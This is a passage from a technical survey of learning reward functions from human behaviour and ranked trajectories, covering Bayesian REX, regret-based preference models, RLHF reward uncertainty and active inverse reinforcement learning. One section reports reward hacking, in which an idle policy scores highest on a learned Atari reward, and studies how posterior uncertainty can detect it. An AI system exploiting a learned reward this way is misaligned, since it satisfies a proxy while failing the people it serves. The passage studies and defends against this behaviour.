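- The person wants to avoid those actions, and always does the opposite of what they want.

Each requires little more than a description of the policy, which any explanation has to reproduce. A sensible explanation needs more because it must also specify which choices are errors and how large each bias is.

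Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which both the rewards and the planner are reversed, because the two are about equally simple. The client's diary fits someone who prefers the worse flats and reliably chooses against his own wishes. Further observation can't separate the explanations, since they predict the same behaviour in every environment. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis avoid the mirror image because their gamma prior makes $\eta$ positive, which is an assumption about people that doesn't come from the data.

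The result about arbitrary planners has a short proof, and the claims about simple absurd explanations hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex. They argue that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, and that people disagree about which choices are rational. But the mirror image doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't recover a person's preferences.

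People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, which suggests that they share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them would let an observer infer the rest from data. Some researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. This works only if the list of biases is right, and a wrong model of the person can lead to confident and harmful decisions.

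Other evidence helps in a similar way. If the client says afterwards that he wishes he had waited, the adviser has a reason to count his signing as a mistake. His remark is also behaviour, so the formal result covers it, and she has to assume he means what he says. But that is easier to defend than assuming he plans a whole search almost optimally. Comparisons between complete trajectories rely on a similar assumption, because a person may recognise a well-run search without being able to carry one out.

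## Inferring rewards from ranked trajectories

Researchers use "preference-based" in two ways. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use it for inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour, without asking the agent anything. Most later work uses it for methods that infer the reward function from someone's comparisons of recorded trajectories.

Suppose the adviser has records of two other people's searches. One person signed for the market flat straight away. The other waited a week in a hostel and then got the canal flat. The adviser asks her client which search he would rather have had.

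### Adding up rewards instead of planning

The usual response model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to whole trajectories. A reward function $R$ gives each trajectory $\tau$ a total $R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} R(s)$, and the probability of a set of comparisons is

$$\Pr(\text{comparisons} \mid R) = \prod_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}},$$

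where $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that the person preferred $\tau_j$, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the answers are.

The adviser can test a candidate reward function by adding up its rewards along the recorded trajectories. She doesn't need to work out the best plan under that candidate or know how likely the canal flat was to become free, as she would when inferring rewards from behaviour. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, identified the planning step as the main obstacle to using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on large problems.

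Comparisons can also distinguish between explanations when behaviour can't. The three reward functions from earlier all predicted an 88% chance that the client would sign for the market flat when the canal flat had an even chance of becoming free, but they make different predictions about how the two recorded searches compare. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

| Reward for a week of waiting | Reward for the canal flat | Total for waiting and getting the canal flat | Total for signing for the market flat | Chance he prefers the search that ended at the canal |
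|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| −2 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 27% |

The explanations differ here because the client is judging one outcome, in which waiting turned out well. His own decision depended only on the average over both outcomes.

### Learning from ranked games

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used this likelihood to train a neural network. Its method, T-REX, learned to play Atari video games from 12 ranked recordings of each game. The recordings came from partly trained agents and were ranked by their true scores, but the network was not given the scores. It learned to assign a reward to each screen so that higher-ranked recordings had higher total rewards. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a new agent to maximise that reward.

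Twelve playthroughs are few examples for a neural network, so for most games the researchers cut them into thousands of pairs of short clips. Each clip was given the rank of the playthrough it came from. Some of these ranks were wrong, because a good playthrough can contain a bad stretch.

The new agents beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. In further tests, crowd workers watched the recordings in pairs and ranked them. The majority judgment was correct for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five games.

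T-REX failed on Hero, where the agent scored nothing. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. T-REX produces only the single reward function that best fits the rankings, so it gives no indication of which results to distrust.

### Bayesian REX

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, replaced the single estimate with a posterior. Sampling all the weights of a large network would be slow, so their method, Bayesian REX, samples only the last layer:

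1. Train a network on the recorded games to turn each screen $s$ into 64 numbers, the features $\phi(s)$. The training tasks include predicting which action the player took between two screens, predicting what comes next, estimating how far apart two screens are in time, reconstructing the image and predicting which of two clips ranks higher.
2. Freeze the network. The reward for a screen is now a weighted sum of its features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, and only the weights $w$ remain unknown.
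3. Add up the features over each recorded game and store the result, $\Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s)$. The game's total reward is then $w^\top \Phi_\tau$ for any weights.
4. Start from random weights of length 1. At each step, change the current weights slightly at random, rescale them to length 1 and calculate the likelihood of the rankings.
5. Accept or reject the new weights by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Repeat 200,000 times, discard the first 5,000 samples and keep every twentieth of the rest.

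Once the feature sums are stored, testing new weights on 12 games takes 768 multiplications and some simple arithmetic, however long the games were. Drawing 100,000 samples with the 66 comparisons from 12 ranked games took about five minutes on a laptop. The older method took more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample, so drawing 100,000 one after another would take over a century.

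Rescaling the weights to length 1 keeps the sampler from drifting towards ever larger rewards. But if $\beta$ is also fixed, rescaling sets in advance how reliable the rankings are assumed to be, and the width of the posterior depends on that assumption.

### Optimal demonstrations or ranked ones

Small problems, where planning takes little computation, allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence. Brown and colleagues used 100 random grids of 36 squares with four features. They gave both methods either optimal demonstrations or random walks ranked by their true reward. The table shows how much value the resulting policy lost compared with the best one.

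| Evidence | Method | 2 demonstrations | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Standard Bayesian | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Optimal demonstrations | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Ranked random walks | Standard Bayesian | 3.512 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Ranked random walks | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.026 | 0.006 |

The standard method does better with optimal demonstrations because it compares each action with every alternative the demonstrator rejected. Bayesian REX had no rankings in that case, so the researchers generated random walks and ranked them below the demonstrations. These rankings give little information about distinctions finer than the one between expert and random behaviour.

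The standard method fails on ranked random walks because it assumes each walk is an attempt to do well. A variant that can also learn from bad examples had a loss of 0.84 at best with 20 walks, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

Thirty ranked walks gave the same loss as thirty optimal demonstrations, but ranking walks and demonstrating optimal ones take different amounts of effort. A complete ranking of thirty walks gives the order of all 435 pairs, and here every pair was in the correct order. The result is most relevant to tasks that people can judge but can't perform well.

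### Results on Atari games

The researchers then tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games, using the same recordings as T-REX. They trained the agents in the last column on the reward function averaged over the posterior.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX | Bayesian REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 |
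| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 |

Bayesian REX beat the best recording in all five games and beat T-REX in three of them. Some of that improvement comes from training the features on additional tasks. The Beam Rider score was around 4,000 when the features were trained only on the rankings. Averaging over the posterior clearly helped in Enduro, where an agent trained on the single most probable reward function scored only 135.

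### Detecting exploitation of a learned reward

An agent can score well on a learned reward without doing what people wanted, a problem called reward hacking. A posterior over reward functions can sometimes reveal this. For reward weights $w$, a policy's expected total reward is $w^\top \Phi_\pi$, where $\Phi_\pi$ is the sum of features over a game, averaged across games played with that policy. After estimating $\Phi_\pi$ once, from 100 games, the researchers could quickly calculate the policy's value under every reward function sampled from the posterior. They reported the mean of these values and the fifth percentile, which 95% of them exceed.

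In Beam Rider, the player shoots at enemy ships. The table compares the weakest and strongest of four partly trained agents with a policy that does nothing.

| Policy | Predicted mean | Fifth percentile | True score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest agent | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| Strongest agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

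Doing nothing is the best policy when policies are judged by their mean predicted reward. Longer games in the recordings tended to have higher scores, so the rankings fit reward functions that give a small reward for every step survived, and the idle player survives until the emulator stops the game. Its predicted reward per step is about 0.001 at the mean and about −0.016 at the fifth percentile. The rankings hardly determine whether an idle step is slightly good or slightly bad, and over a game of 100,000 steps this small uncertainty adds up to a large uncertainty about the total reward.

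A point estimate would hide this, and so would training an agent on the average reward, because the idle policy looks good on average. To benefit from the posterior, a developer has to use its spread, for example by rejecting policies with a very low fifth percentile.

That rule can also reject good policies because they are unfamiliar. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out rows of bricks. An agent trained on the most probable reward function scored 401, but its fifth percentile was −370, compared with 1 for the idle policy, which never releases the ball. None of the recordings had scored above 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about whether reaching the upper rows was good.

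The researchers resolved the problem by adding two games to the ranking, one by the successful agent, ranked above all 12 recordings, and one by the idle policy, ranked below them. When they reran the sampler, the fifth percentile was 289 for the successful agent and −13.5 for the idle policy, whose mean fell from 41 to −5.

In Seaquest, the posterior did not show that the idle policy was overrated. That policy had a predicted mean of 2,472 and a fifth percentile of 843, while the best partly trained agent had a mean of only about 56. One more ranked recording again corrected the beliefs, but someone first had to suspect that the idle policy needed checking.

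Simpler measures of uncertainty had mixed results. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to approximate a posterior, gave the idle policy a high fifth percentile in three of the five games. An ensemble of five T-REX networks trained from different random starting points gave the idle policy the lowest predicted mean in all five games, including Seaquest, but was worse at ranking ordinary agents. The evidence therefore doesn't show that sampling the last layer is the most reliable way to detect this kind of failure.

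### Missing features

Brown and colleagues note that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler has run long enough and the rankings are accurate. The first condition is probably the hardest to check. The features come from 12 games played by agents at different stages of training, and every sampled reward function is a weighted sum of the same 64 numbers. If these numbers leave out something that matters, every sampled function leaves it out too, and the posterior can be narrow but wrong.

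### What people compare

The likelihood also assumes that people judge a trajectory by its total reward. Suppose the client instead asks which person made the better decision. Given the even chance of getting the canal flat, waiting had an expected value of 2 and signing had a value of 3, so the person who waited made a mistake and was lucky. The client therefore prefers the search in which the person signed. An adviser who assumes the client is comparing totals would wrongly conclude that waiting and getting the canal flat is worth less to the client than the market flat.

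Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a response model of this second kind. It replaces the total reward with regret, the amount of value that the agent's choices gave up:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[\max_a Q^*(s_t,a) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The person who waited has a regret of 1 and the person who signed has none, so the client prefers the one who signed with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.

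Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned a delivery game with known rewards. The regret model gave the recorded choices a geometric mean probability of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the total reward model and 0.50 for guessing. The difference is slight, but when they learned rewards from small sets of these choices, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often. With large sets, both models did well.

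Total reward has another weakness when people compare clips of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals by the same amount, so the predicted answers stay the same. But it can change which policy is best. If the reward is −1 per step, an agent should reach its goal quickly, but adding 2 to each step's reward means it should never finish. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, and that comparisons based on totals sometimes don't.

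However, regret depends on Q-values, so it brings back the planning problem. Knox and colleagues approximate the Q-values using policies prepared in advance. In the flat example, regret also no longer separates the three explanations, since all three give the same difference between signing and waiting. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes the continued use of total reward to its simplicity and the research already built on it.

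### Posteriors for larger reward models

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) try to represent uncertainty in more of the network without losing speed. They train a network briefly, record how its weights change, and keep 200 directions that capture most of this movement. These directions can involve every layer. They represent their belief as a Gaussian over positions along these directions. After each comparison, they update the belief without revisiting earlier comparisons, using an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the response model as a linear function near the current estimate.

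On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, the method ran more than 40 times as fast as sampling the last layer by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and about five times as fast as an ensemble. It predicted new comparisons at least as well as the alternatives. But the final policies were about equally good whichever method had learned the reward, so a better posterior didn't noticeably improve behaviour in these tests.

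Most of the answers were simulated, and the networks were small. A Gaussian has only one peak, so Zhou and Biyik designed the method for a single person's preferences. None of the methods they compared did well on answers from a crowd.

For language models, most methods still model uncertainty in only a small part of the network. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) keeps the language model fixed and approximates the posterior over about 512 weights by a Gaussian centred on its peak. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the features and the last layer's weights as random, using the features to represent noise in people's preferences and the weights to represent the model's uncertainty.

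These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the calibration of ensembles and approximate posteriors, and also counts how often a model is confident and wrong. Its results suggest that the language model's size and starting weights matter most, and that many earlier studies would have done better to start from a model already trained to score answers.

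*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that recording slight and strong preferences as the same choice harms calibration. The paper recommends collecting degrees of confidence and training with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The Bradley–Terry loss can also use partial preferences, and Knox and colleagues used it with ties recorded as one half, so collecting the degrees of confidence probably matters most.

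Calibration can also be measured within an answer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) scores individual reasoning steps, and its method had an average Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.167 for a rival method.

### Rewards with several objectives

A single total can hide conflicts between goals, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) give each trajectory a vector of returns, one for each objective, and assume a person compares weighted sums of them. Each weighted sum has the same form as $w^\top \Phi_\tau$ in Bayesian REX, but they allow a range of weights. They aim to recover the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on another.

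With $d$ objectives, they argue that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The result is theoretical, and the method estimates weights by logistic regression without calculating a posterior. The proof also appears to require knowing which comparisons share the same weights. This is realistic when each answer is labelled with the person who gave it, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), where experts share features but each has private weights.

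A range of weights can therefore reflect either uncertainty about one client or a difference between two. If the adviser has asked one client only a few questions, her posterior covers many possible trade-offs between rent and quiet, and further answers will narrow it. If she is advising two partners who weigh rent and quiet differently, further answers will only make the difference clearer.

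## Choosing which demonstrations and trajectory comparisons to request

An adviser who reads her client's diary can learn only from the decisions it records, but if she sets up the decisions herself, she can choose more informative ones. Suppose the client in the hostel can sign for the market flat, worth 3 to him, or wait for the canal flat. The adviser thinks the canal flat is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8 to him, and she knows that his inverse temperature $\eta$ is 2. If she asks him to act out a week in which the canal flat has only a 10% chance of becoming free, he will almost certainly sign for the market flat whether the canal flat is worth 4 or 8, so the expected information gain is about 0.001 bits. If the chance is 50%, he signs with probability 0.88 if the canal flat is worth 4 and 0.12 if it is worth 8, and the expected gain is 0.47 bits.

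Researchers call this active inverse reinforcement learning. In most versions the observer picks a starting state, and the demonstrator acts from there for one step or a whole trajectory. In some versions the observer can also change the environment, as the adviser did here, or ask for comparisons of recorded trajectories instead of demonstrations.

### Three selection rules and where they fail

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) constructs small examples in which earlier rules for choosing demonstrations fail.

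Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed the first such rule in 2009. The posterior over rewards implies a distribution over the demonstrator's action probabilities in each state, and their rule is to ask about the state where that distribution has the highest entropy. Suppose the adviser knows that her client prefers flat A to flat B, but the gap is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1. The probability that he picks A is then equally likely to be 0.62 or 0.88, so the entropy is 1 bit. For flats C and D, she thinks there is an 82% chance that he likes them equally and a 9% chance each way that one is better by 1, so the entropy is 0.86 bits. Under the rule she asks about A and B, although she already knows which of those two to recommend.

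The numbers for C and D come from Bajgar and colleagues. In their version of the other choice, both probabilities are above 0.999. The practical form of the rule sorts probabilities into ten ranges and would treat these two as equal, so only the exact form fails on their example. With smaller gaps, as here, the practical form fails too.

Brown, Cui and Niekum suggested in 2018 that the observer should look for possible large losses. She starts with the apprentice policy, the one she would currently follow on the demonstrator's behalf. For each starting state, she calculates this policy's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy. She then asks about the state with the highest value at risk, which is a high percentile of that regret under the posterior.

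This can lead her to ask about the wrong decision, because regret from an early state includes mistakes made later. Suppose the client first chooses between two letting agencies, one worth 2 to him and the other −2, and then between two flats, one worth 10 and the other −10. The adviser doesn't know which is which in either pair. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 90th percentile of regret is 22 from the first decision and 20 from the second, so the rule has her ask about the agencies. If he answers correctly, her expected regret, averaged over the two starting points, falls from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the flats would have reduced it to 1.

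Kweon, Hwang and Park's 2023 rule was the first to request whole trajectories. It adds up the entropy of the demonstrator's predicted action in each state along the trajectory he is expected to follow. Like choosing questions by answer entropy alone, this goes wrong when the demonstrator doesn't care which action he takes. If two identical flats are free in the same building, the client's choice between them has an entropy of 1 bit however often he makes it. The entropy of his other choices falls as the adviser learns about them, so an adviser following the rule ends up asking only about the identical flats.

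### Information about rewards or about mistakes

Expected information gain avoids this problem, as it does when the adviser asks questions. Bajgar and colleagues' first rule, Reward-EIG, applies it directly to the reward function. This suits, for example, a researcher who wants to know what motivates a mouse in a maze. If the aim is only to act well on someone's behalf, some of that information is unnecessary because it can't change any decision.

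Their other rule, PAC-EIG, selects queries for information about the apprentice policy's mistakes. They show why targeting the policy's total regret instead fails. Suppose one option is worth 0 and two others are worth 50 and −100, but nobody knows which of those two is which. The apprentice takes the option worth 0, so its regret is certain to be 50. Queries then have no uncertainty about regret to reduce, even though the apprentice is certainly making a mistake.

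They therefore compare the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. The immediate regret relative to action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\},$$

where $\pi$ is the apprentice policy. In the example, the regret relative to each risky option is either 50 or 0, so a demonstration is informative. PAC-EIG sorts every such regret into one of three categories: zero, below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, or at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the total loss that the observer will tolerate. To choose a starting state, it works as follows:

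1. Draw reward functions from the posterior and calculate the Q-values for each.
2. In every state, let the apprentice take the action most likely to be optimal.
3. For each sampled reward function, work out the category of every immediate regret.
4. For each possible starting state, simulate demonstrations and estimate how much better one could predict them if one knew the categories.
5. Request a demonstration from the state with the highest score, update the posterior and repeat.

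A mistake in a state that the apprentice seldom visits has little effect overall. A weighted version of the rule therefore multiplies each state's immediate regret by the expected discounted number of visits to that state.

### The guarantee

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Here it means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the apprentice's regret is below $\varepsilon$. Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG eventually reaches this standard. If no policy meets it yet, there must be a state where the apprentice's action has at least a $\delta/N$ chance of being worse than the best one by $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ or more, where $N$ is the number of states. The same action has at least a $1/k$ chance of being optimal, where $k$ is the number of actions, because the apprentice always takes the likeliest candidate. A demonstrator would behave differently in these two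 cases, so one more observation has an expected gain of at least

$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\eta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4k^2(k-1)^3N}.$$

The initial uncertainty about the categories is at most $Nk(k-1)\log 3$. Dividing this by the minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations. The middle category is needed for the proof because it separates the other two. With a single threshold, a demonstrator just above it would act almost exactly like one just below it.

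Earlier guarantees for active inverse reinforcement learning assumed a demonstrator who never errs, so seeing one action in each state was enough to determine the optimal policy. This guarantee allows errors, but it requires the demonstrator to be Boltzmann-rational with a known $\eta$. The observer must also know the transition probabilities, and the proof covers only finite sets of states and actions. The probability $1-\delta$ is calculated under the observer's posterior. If the demonstrator errs more often than the observer assumes, that posterior can be overconfident, and the guarantee then offers little protection.

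The bound is also far too loose for planning how many demonstrations to request. For a grid of 100 squares with five actions, $\eta = 4$, a discount factor of 0.9, and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ equal to 0.1, it comes to about nine trillion demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim the bound is tight. They put more weight on its qualitative implication that learning can't get stuck the way it does with Kweon's rule.

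### Results in gridworlds

They tested the rules on three kinds of grid in which an agent moved one square at a time. They ran 16 random versions of each experiment, with 150 queries per run. Simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators answered the queries.

| Environment | What each query returned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, with three unknown rewards and a trap that the agent can't leave | A whole trajectory | Both information rules led to an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs. Kweon's rule always asked about the trap and learned nothing useful. |
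| 10 × 10, with a random reward in each square and two starting squares | One action | The weighted regret rule reached zero regret by query 50. Reward-EIG and value at risk had higher regret. |
| 8 × 8, with a random reward in each square and any starting square | One action | The information rules and value at risk did about equally well. Kweon's rule stopped improving much after about 50 queries. |

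In the 10 × 10 grid, the weighted rule also met the PAC standard with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ by query 50. Plain PAC-EIG, the version the theorem covers, did only about as well as Reward-EIG and value at risk. Most of the improvement therefore came from ignoring squares the apprentice would rarely visit. When every square could be a starting point, learning about rewards and learning about mistakes led to similar results.

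Value at risk did well despite the counterexample, and Bajgar and colleagues call it a strong option. The experiments somewhat favoured all the Bayesian rules, because the demonstrators followed the response model that the inference assumed.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, compared requesting whole trajectories with requesting single actions. A whole trajectory was more useful than one action. But trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the same number of separately chosen actions was more useful still, because the observer could request each one where it would reveal most. The better choice depends on how much of the demonstrator's time each takes. Driving through a simulator for a minute may be easier than saying what one would do in dozens of unrelated snapshots.

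### Asking a designer to choose between reward functions

A demonstration of good behaviour reveals little about which kinds of bad behaviour are worse. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a designer whose program buys flights. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the right flight in training, a direct daytime one. She has forgotten to penalise night flights, but nothing in training reveals this, and the program later buys one.

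Their method asks her to choose between reward functions instead. One question might offer two that both ignore stopovers, where one would make the program buy a cheap night flight and the other a dearer daytime flight. She needn't judge the formulas, only the resulting purchases. If $r^*$ is her true reward function, the probability that she chooses candidate $w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*(\xi) \mid w]\big),$$

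where $\xi$ is the behaviour that $w$ produces in training. The method selects each question by expected information gain.

If the designer makes no errors, asking her to compare candidate reward functions two at a time can reveal her complete ranking, while asking her to pick the best from the full set reveals only her top choice. In simulations, asking about small random sets led to better behaviour in new environments than repeatedly asking about the full set, after as few as five questions. Actively choosing the sets improved the results substantially. A greedy search that builds each question by adding one reward function at a time did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions.

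Another version fixes most of the feature weights and lets the designer adjust one or a few, perhaps with sliders. This version worked even when the true reward included feature interactions that the questions left out, as long as the inference allowed for those interactions.

All the answers in these experiments came from the assumed response model, with the correct value of $\beta$. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that large sets are as easy to choose from as small ones, an assumption they call unrealistic. If a feature never appears in training, the method can't learn its weight from any of these questions.

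### Selecting pairs of trajectories

For comparisons, the observer chooses a pair of trajectories and asks which is better. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing the pair that removes the most volume from the distribution over reward weights $w$. Each answer $r$ to a query $q$ multiplies the density at $w$ by $\Pr(r \mid q, w)$ and so removes the rest. Taking the less helpful of the two answers, the score is

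$$\min_r\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - \Pr(r \mid q, w)\big].$$

Suppose the adviser shows her client the same search twice. Whatever his weights are, he picks each copy with probability one half, so the score is one half. No pair can score higher, because the expected volumes removed by the two answers always add up to one. Yet either answer halves the density everywhere, and rescaling restores it exactly, so the adviser learns nothing from a question that achieves the maximum score.

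Bıyık and colleagues reported this flaw in 2019 and replaced the score with expected information gain. Volume removal also gives a score of one half to the earlier pair with a utility gap of either 3 or −3, which was worth 0.72 bits, so it can't distinguish that pair from the identical searches. Kweon's rule makes the same mistake. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) write in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that information gain has also performed better in experiments.

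Choosing trajectory pairs by information gain can produce strange questions. Katz and colleagues show an example from a driving simulator. In one trajectory the car repeatedly crashes into another car, and in the other it leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer would reveal how the person weighs collisions against staying on the road, but it may reveal little about how they like to be driven.

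Their alternative takes two sets of weights, $w_i$ and $w_j$, from the posterior and shows the best trajectory for each. It chooses the two sets that maximise

$$p(w_i)\,p(w_j) + \mu\,\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert,$$

so both are plausible but they differ enough for the person to notice. The constant $\mu$ sets the balance between these two aims. Each trajectory is then sensible by some standard, which Mindermann and colleagues also consider an advantage of asking about reward functions.

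Katz and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers 100 such questions each. They used the answers to train a neural network that added one learned feature to four hand-written ones, such as keeping to the lane. This improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The study compared sets of features, not ways of choosing questions, so it doesn't show whether realistic pairs require more answers.

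### Why designing over trajectories is difficult

The D-optimal designs discussed earlier choose from a fixed list of comparisons, but a list of trajectories is usually too long to manage. If a search lasts 12 weeks and the client has three possible actions each week, there are 531,441 sequences of actions and about 141 billion pairs of sequences. Chance events multiply these numbers further. The adviser also can't choose a trajectory directly, because she can choose a policy that waits for the canal flat but doesn't control whether the flat becomes free.

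*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by designing visitation frequencies instead of trajectories. A policy's visitation frequencies give the probability of being in each state at each step. With five possible situations and three actions a week, 12 weeks require only 180 numbers, one for each combination of week, situation and action. The paper's method, ED-PBRL, plans $K$ policies in advance. At each step, the person sees one option from each policy and picks a favourite.

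The information in an answer depends on the unknown choice probabilities, so Schacht and colleagues replace them all with $1/K$. For two options, this amounts to fixing $p(1-p)$ at 0.25, the shortcut that many of the earlier designs take, and it has the same drawback. If $d_q$ lists the frequencies for policy $q$ at one step, $\bar d$ is their average over the policies and the rows of $\Phi$ are the features of the states, their formula for the information is

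$$\Phi^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(\bar d) - \bar d\,\bar d^{\,\top}\big)\Phi.$$

The method adds this up over all the steps and maximises a single-number summary, such as the A- or D-criterion. The problem is concave, so the Frank–Wolfe algorithm converges to the best solution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ iterations. Each iteration is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, where a state's reward is the rate at which visiting it would increase the criterion. With a vocabulary of about 5,000 words and phrases, the calculation took around ten minutes on one GPU.

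However, this formula doesn't quite equal the expected information, even with the choice probabilities fixed, because it depends only on the average of the policies. Suppose one policy always shows the canal flat and another always shows the market flat. Two policies that each choose between these flats by tossing a coin have the same average, so they get the same score. But half the time they show the client the same flat twice, and the adviser learns nothing from the answer. Their true expected information is therefore half that of the first pair. The convergence guarantee applies to the formula, which doesn't account for these wasted questions.

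Schacht and colleagues tested the method on prompts for an image generator. Each prompt had six parts, such as a subject, a style and a kind of lighting. After each part was added, the language model GPT-4.1-mini picked the best of four images, judging them by a written description of one of ten styles. After 300 choices, the fitted reward model predicted 60.4% of held-out choices on average, compared with 51.1% when the prompts were random and 25% for guessing.

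The results varied widely between styles. ED-PBRL did 28 percentage points better than random prompts for "cyberpunk", but it did worse for three of the ten styles, including "forest", where it was 23 points behind. The test description suggests that each method predicted choices between its own prompts. If so, some of ED-PBRL's advantage may come from producing sets of images that are easier to tell apart.

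Another version replaces the fixed vocabulary with four small language models that write prompts freely. It calculates the information from the prompts drawn, so repeated options lower the score. The four models learned to write clearly different kinds of prompt, but this version is not guaranteed to find the best design.

### Exploring at random and selecting afterwards

ED-PBRL plans its policies before anyone answers. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method for an agent that has to learn what people want while it acts. A natural but computationally intractable approach is to find the policy whose expected features differ most from those of a reference policy, measured in the directions where the reward weights are still uncertain. This means maximising a convex function over the possible visitation frequencies. Such a function can have many separate peaks,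 and the problem is intractable even with few states and known transition probabilities.

The method avoids this search by adding random noise to the reward. It works in batches:

1. Draw reward weights from a Gaussian centred on the current estimate, with a wider spread in directions that are less certain.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find a good policy for those weights, and record one trajectory from it and one from a policy trained on the current estimate.
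3. Repeat without asking anyone anything, until asking about every recorded pair would increase the determinant of the information matrix by a set factor.
4. Choose pairs greedily by the D-criterion until the selected questions reach the same determinant.
5. Send these questions out together, refit the weights and start a new batch.

People can therefore answer in parallel, and the number of batches grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. The greedy step may select the same pair more than once, so the method suits a group better than one person.

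After $T$ rounds, the total regret is with high probability at most of order

$$\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features. The average regret per round thus shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The constant $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. If utility gaps between trajectories can reach 5, it multiplies the bound by about 12, and if they can reach 10, by about 148. Trajectories add up rewards over many steps, so gaps of this size are easy to reach. The theorem also assumes a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any weights.

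The experiment used a simulated cart balancing a pole, with preferences generated from the task's own reward. The basic method, which asks about every pair, needed at most 150 comparisons to perform about as well as an agent that was trained on the true reward and read it about 4.9 million times. The version with batches and D-optimal selection performed best and used the fewest comparisons. The method reduces the number of human answers needed, but it still has to train a policy in simulation for every draw of the weights. In the worst case, the number of questions must still grow in proportion to $T$ for regret to grow only as $\sqrt T$, so optimal design can greatly reduce the number on some problems but hardly reduce it on others.

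### Demonstrations or comparisons

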